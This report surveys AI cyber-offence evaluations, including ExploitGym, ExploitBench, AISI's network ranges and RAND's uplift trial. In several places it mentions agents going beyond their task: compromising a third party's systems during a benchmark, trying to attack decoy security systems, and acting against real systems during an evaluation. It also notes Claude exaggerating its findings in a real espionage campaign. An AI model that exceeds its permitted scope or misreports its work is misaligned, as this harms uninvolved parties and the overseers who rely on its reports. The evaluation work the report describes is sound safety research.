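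Time was another limit. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding more well after two hours. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored lower than Opus 4.6 (7 against 15) because it often classed a flaw as unexploitable early on and stopped. Its score may reflect stopping early as much as a lack of skill.

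The comparison between the top two models isn't perfectly even. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Only a Claude agent judged whether its exploits used the intended flaw, while most other models had two judges, one based on GPT-5.5. In a check against human experts, the Claude judge was right in 56 of 58 cases, and both times it was wrong, it credited an exploit that hadn't used the intended flaw. That error rate is too small to account for Mythos Preview's lead.

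ExploitGym also allows a new estimate of cost per exploit. GPT-5.5 built 120 exploits in 898 runs, at an average of $34.55 per run, so each exploit cost about $259. That is nearly 30 times the figure for GPT-4 in 2024, but the flaws are much harder than those GPT-4 was given, and the total includes money spent on flaws that may be impossible to exploit. An attacker willing to use any flaw would pay less, since GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags by any route, at about $148 each. The open model GLM-5.1 cost only $6.39 per run, but it built just four exploits, at over $1,400 each.

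### Later results on ExploitGym and real patches

Published scores have risen since May, but not steadily. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 specialised for security. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber in November, but only 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Either GPT-5.6 Cyber was worse than its predecessor or OpenAI changed the test conditions. If the 48.5% refers to the full set, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about 435 flaws, far more than all the models in the original study combined.

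OpenAI's tests on Linux suggest a similar jump. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them. With the same tools, GPT-5.6 Sol had built working exploits for 166.

Anthropic has tested a harder version of the one-day setting, in which the model starts from a security patch. The patch shows what the developers changed, but the attacker still has to work out how to use that to attack people who haven't installed it. Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. Users need time to update, so the faster attackers can build an exploit, the more users are still exposed. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

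ExploitGym has also shown that such tests can be dangerous, so testers have to contain the agents they score. OpenAI disclosed that agents running the benchmark had compromised a third party's systems, in what it calls the Hugging Face incident. The company then added decoy security systems to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the decoys instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

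### ExploitBench and partial progress

ExploitGym gives no credit to an agent that gets most of the way to an exploit, but ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives partial credit. It tests agents on 41 recent V8 flaws and records which stages they complete. The stages run from reaching the flawed code and reproducing the crash, through reading and writing memory at will, to running the attacker's own code.

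The July 2026 results for the Chinese model Kimi K3, published just before the planned release of its weights, show this difference. NIST reports a score of 32%, above the 24% of GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks. But Kimi K3 didn't achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, so its whole score came from partial progress. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), and achieved full code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

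Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it.

By September, ExploitBench could no longer separate the strongest models. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100%. The company worried that information about the flaws had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra achieved code execution on these much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far fewer tokens. Astra's two real zero-days came from this test.

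OpenAI then had experts test Astra on a browser and an operating system with their defences in place. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it chained several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI had earlier said only that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level, but it concluded from the combined evidence that Astra had reached it.

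## Whether test scores predict real attacks

Before April 2025, no model could solve any of AISI's expert-level CTF tasks. A year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time when allowed up to 50 million tokens per run. That is a large gain in skill, but researchers disagree about how well such scores predict what a model could do to a real company.

### The dispute over CTF scores

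A CTF task is easier than a real attack. Its author has planted a flaw, so there is always a way in. Most tasks test one skill, such as breaking a cipher or exploiting a web form. Nobody is guarding the target, so the agent loses nothing by setting off alarms. It could try thousands of passwords on a CTF login page, whereas a company's system would probably lock the account and alert someone.

CTFs also leave out much of what attackers do. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argued that tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect scouting a target, avoiding detection and keeping access to a machine. This matters because the skills don't all improve together. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection,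 it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which presents an agent that wins capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, warns that these wins don't guarantee success in real networks, where opponents adapt. It adds that optimising for captured flags may produce agents that are good mainly at capturing flags.

By contrast, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) argues that well-chosen CTF tasks are a useful stand-in for real attacks. The tasks can use flaws from real software, and a series of them can imitate the steps of a longer attack. But linking unguarded tasks together does not add the defenses that a real attacker may face.

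Others reply that a score is a floor, because better scaffolds and larger budgets would raise it. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) points out that researchers have often reported a low score for a model, only for others to get much more out of it later. AISI has seen the same effect in its own tests. To compare models over time, it limits each one to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. With that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time too, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

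A capture-the-flag (CTF) score may understate a model's skill at CTF-like tasks if the model was tested on a small budget, and still overstate its chances against a guarded network, because the test has no defenders.

The tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the limits of the best models. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for the best models to complete it 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that AISI could no longer measure their limits reliably. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit.

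### From single tasks to whole networks

Cyber ranges address the objection about isolated skills because a model must combine many steps into one attack. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier version got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

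Attempts are cheap. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token attempt on these ranges cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

The two ranges still had most of the other weaknesses of CTFs. AISI built in a route for the attacker, gave the agent network access at the start, and included no active defenders. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

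### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the network's defences, including a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for signs of attack.

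The agent started on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login details. Its goal was to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research part of the network, and AISI gave it no other guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

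| Model | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The title of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long.

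Both Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It is evidence that agents can succeed even when a test's author has not left a familiar weakness for them to find.

#### What a dozen runs can show

With so few runs, luck can change a success rate considerably. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

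| Range and model | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, first Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower, newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

When a model succeeds in 12 of 12 runs, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the success rate *p* at which twelve successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving *p*¹² = 0.025 gives about 74%, so a model that fails about one run in four could still succeed in all 12.

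The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview is better at that range. If the two versions were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

All 12 runs used the same network, so these intervals account only for chance variation between runs. They don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on other networks.

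#### How the test differed from a real company

The most serious problem was a misconfigured router, which let the agent disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the ones that face outward. The agent still had no login details, but AISI says it effectively began with a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a fairly well-protected network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI's next version will test the two starting points separately.

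No human or AI security team was defending either. The protective software ran automatically, but nobody investigated its warnings or cut off the attacker. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for a real team to respond if it had noticed the attack. The test doesn't show whether the model would have avoided detection.

AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for login credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so flaws fixed since then may have remained open. Either could have made the attack easier.

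The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. This could have made the attack easier, because the agent had less to search, or harder, because it had fewer ways in. For example, a real attacker might start by tricking an employee, which was impossible here.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions that the public uses. The agents had no internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened its controls on internet access after agents acted against real systems during an AISI evaluation in 2026. Tighter controls make tests safer but less like real attacks.

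Some limits of the tests can make scores understate what AI could do in a real attack. AISI calls the results a floor, because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them.

#### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Zero Energy is directly relevant to how OpenAI rates its models. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level by building zero-day exploits or, given only a general goal, by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. OpenAI's safety report of 17 November rates both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models.

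Whether they do depends on what counts as "hardened". Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not find that it could successfully attack fully hardened ones. Zero Energy was much better protected than AISI's earlier ranges, but no one was defending it and some protections were off, so it wasn't fully hardened as a bank's network might be. The results on this range show that the models can plan and carry out a new attack without help, which is the part of the definition that earlier tests had trouble measuring. They are weaker evidence of what the models can do against targets with every defence working.

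#### A test on a defended network

Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on finding flaws in compiled software and on breaking into a defended company network. Each model issued commands one at a time, with no supporting software. Only Claude Mythos reached the end, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. As the title indicates, the ranking no longer held once a cheap tool was added. Testing a model alone can therefore be a poor guide to what attackers could do, since they can add whatever software helps.

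### RAND's trial and its retest

All these tests measure what an agent can do alone. To measure uplift, or how much AI helps human attackers, AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to run a randomised trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Each attack was a chain of tasks. Half the participants had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had none.

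Most of the differences in completion rates were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them more with getting started than with the later steps. Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, but this difference wasn't significant either.

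A trial of this size could easily miss a useful amount of help from AI, so an insignificant result doesn't mean that AI made no difference. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices would have had AI and 39 would not, and the difference between two groups that small can have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The two harder chains were even less informative, since almost nobody finished them with or without AI.

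The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those refused needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from public models with safeguards on, which most novices would have, and not the uplift an attacker might get from an unrestricted model.

In June 2026, RAND published a retest of the same challenges, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

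Within months of the trial, a publicly available tool could solve the harder challenges, so the trial is no longer a good guide to what novices can do with AI. The participants had used AI as a chatbot, which meant they had to understand its advice, type the commands and work out what had gone wrong. When the model runs as an agent, it does most of that itself.

The retest doesn't measure uplift. It had no novices and no control group, and RAND researchers ran the agent. A novice might fail to install Claude Code, give up after a refusal, or not notice that the agent was stuck. If most novices could get past these problems, the uplift on the harder chains would be very large, because almost no one in the trial finished those chains. An experienced attacker who could already solve them would mainly save time. Only another trial with human participants could measure either effect.

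In the retest, one model used progress that another model had left behind on the target, which saved it time and money. At least one result may therefore be slightly too good, although Sperisen and colleagues note that real agents could exploit a half-repaired system in the same way. The challenges also had no active defenders, which the researchers think future tests will need.

### Evidence from real attacks

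In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions.

This case shows that an agent can carry out much of an attack on real organisations, which no CTF or range can establish. Claude also sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have login details that didn't work. Test scores tend to hide this weakness because a false claim in a CTF just earns no flag. In a real campaign, people have to spend time checking such claims, and acting on a wrong one might expose the attack.

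This account comes mainly from Anthropic, which can report only the misuse of its own models that it detects. Attackers who run an open model on their own computers leave no usage records for the model's developer to check.

Other records suggest that many attackers use AI for more ordinary jobs. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Their examples include researching published flaws, fixing malicious scripts and writing more convincing emails for fraud. They concluded in 2025 that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. They based part of that conclusion on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved only 11 of 50 private CTF tasks and so is a poor guide to current models. But fraudsters don't need a model that can solve expert CTFs to write their emails, and a CTF score wouldn't predict how well those emails work.

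A test of difficult hacking skills might wrongly rank how dangerous attackers are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared a year of AI-enabled attacks with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The results challenge the assumption that attackers are more dangerous if they are more sophisticated or use a wider range of techniques.

Real attacks seem to be becoming more autonomous. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* mentions a recent case in which a group of agents kept up an intrusion for several days and crossed several security boundaries. This is closer to what the ranges test than help with emails is, but a single case can't show how well range scores predict success in real attacks.

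Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses some sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's public release caused no cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those benchmarks were nearly saturated and that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview. When it combined about fifteen benchmarks, a later version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5.

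Even if the two models were equal, the lack of a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the scores exaggerate the danger. The public got GPT-5.5 with its default filters on, and with those filters it built no exploits in ExploitGym. Defenders were also using AI to find and fix flaws at the same time. The lack of a catastrophe could also mean that the safeguards worked or that attackers had not yet changed their methods.
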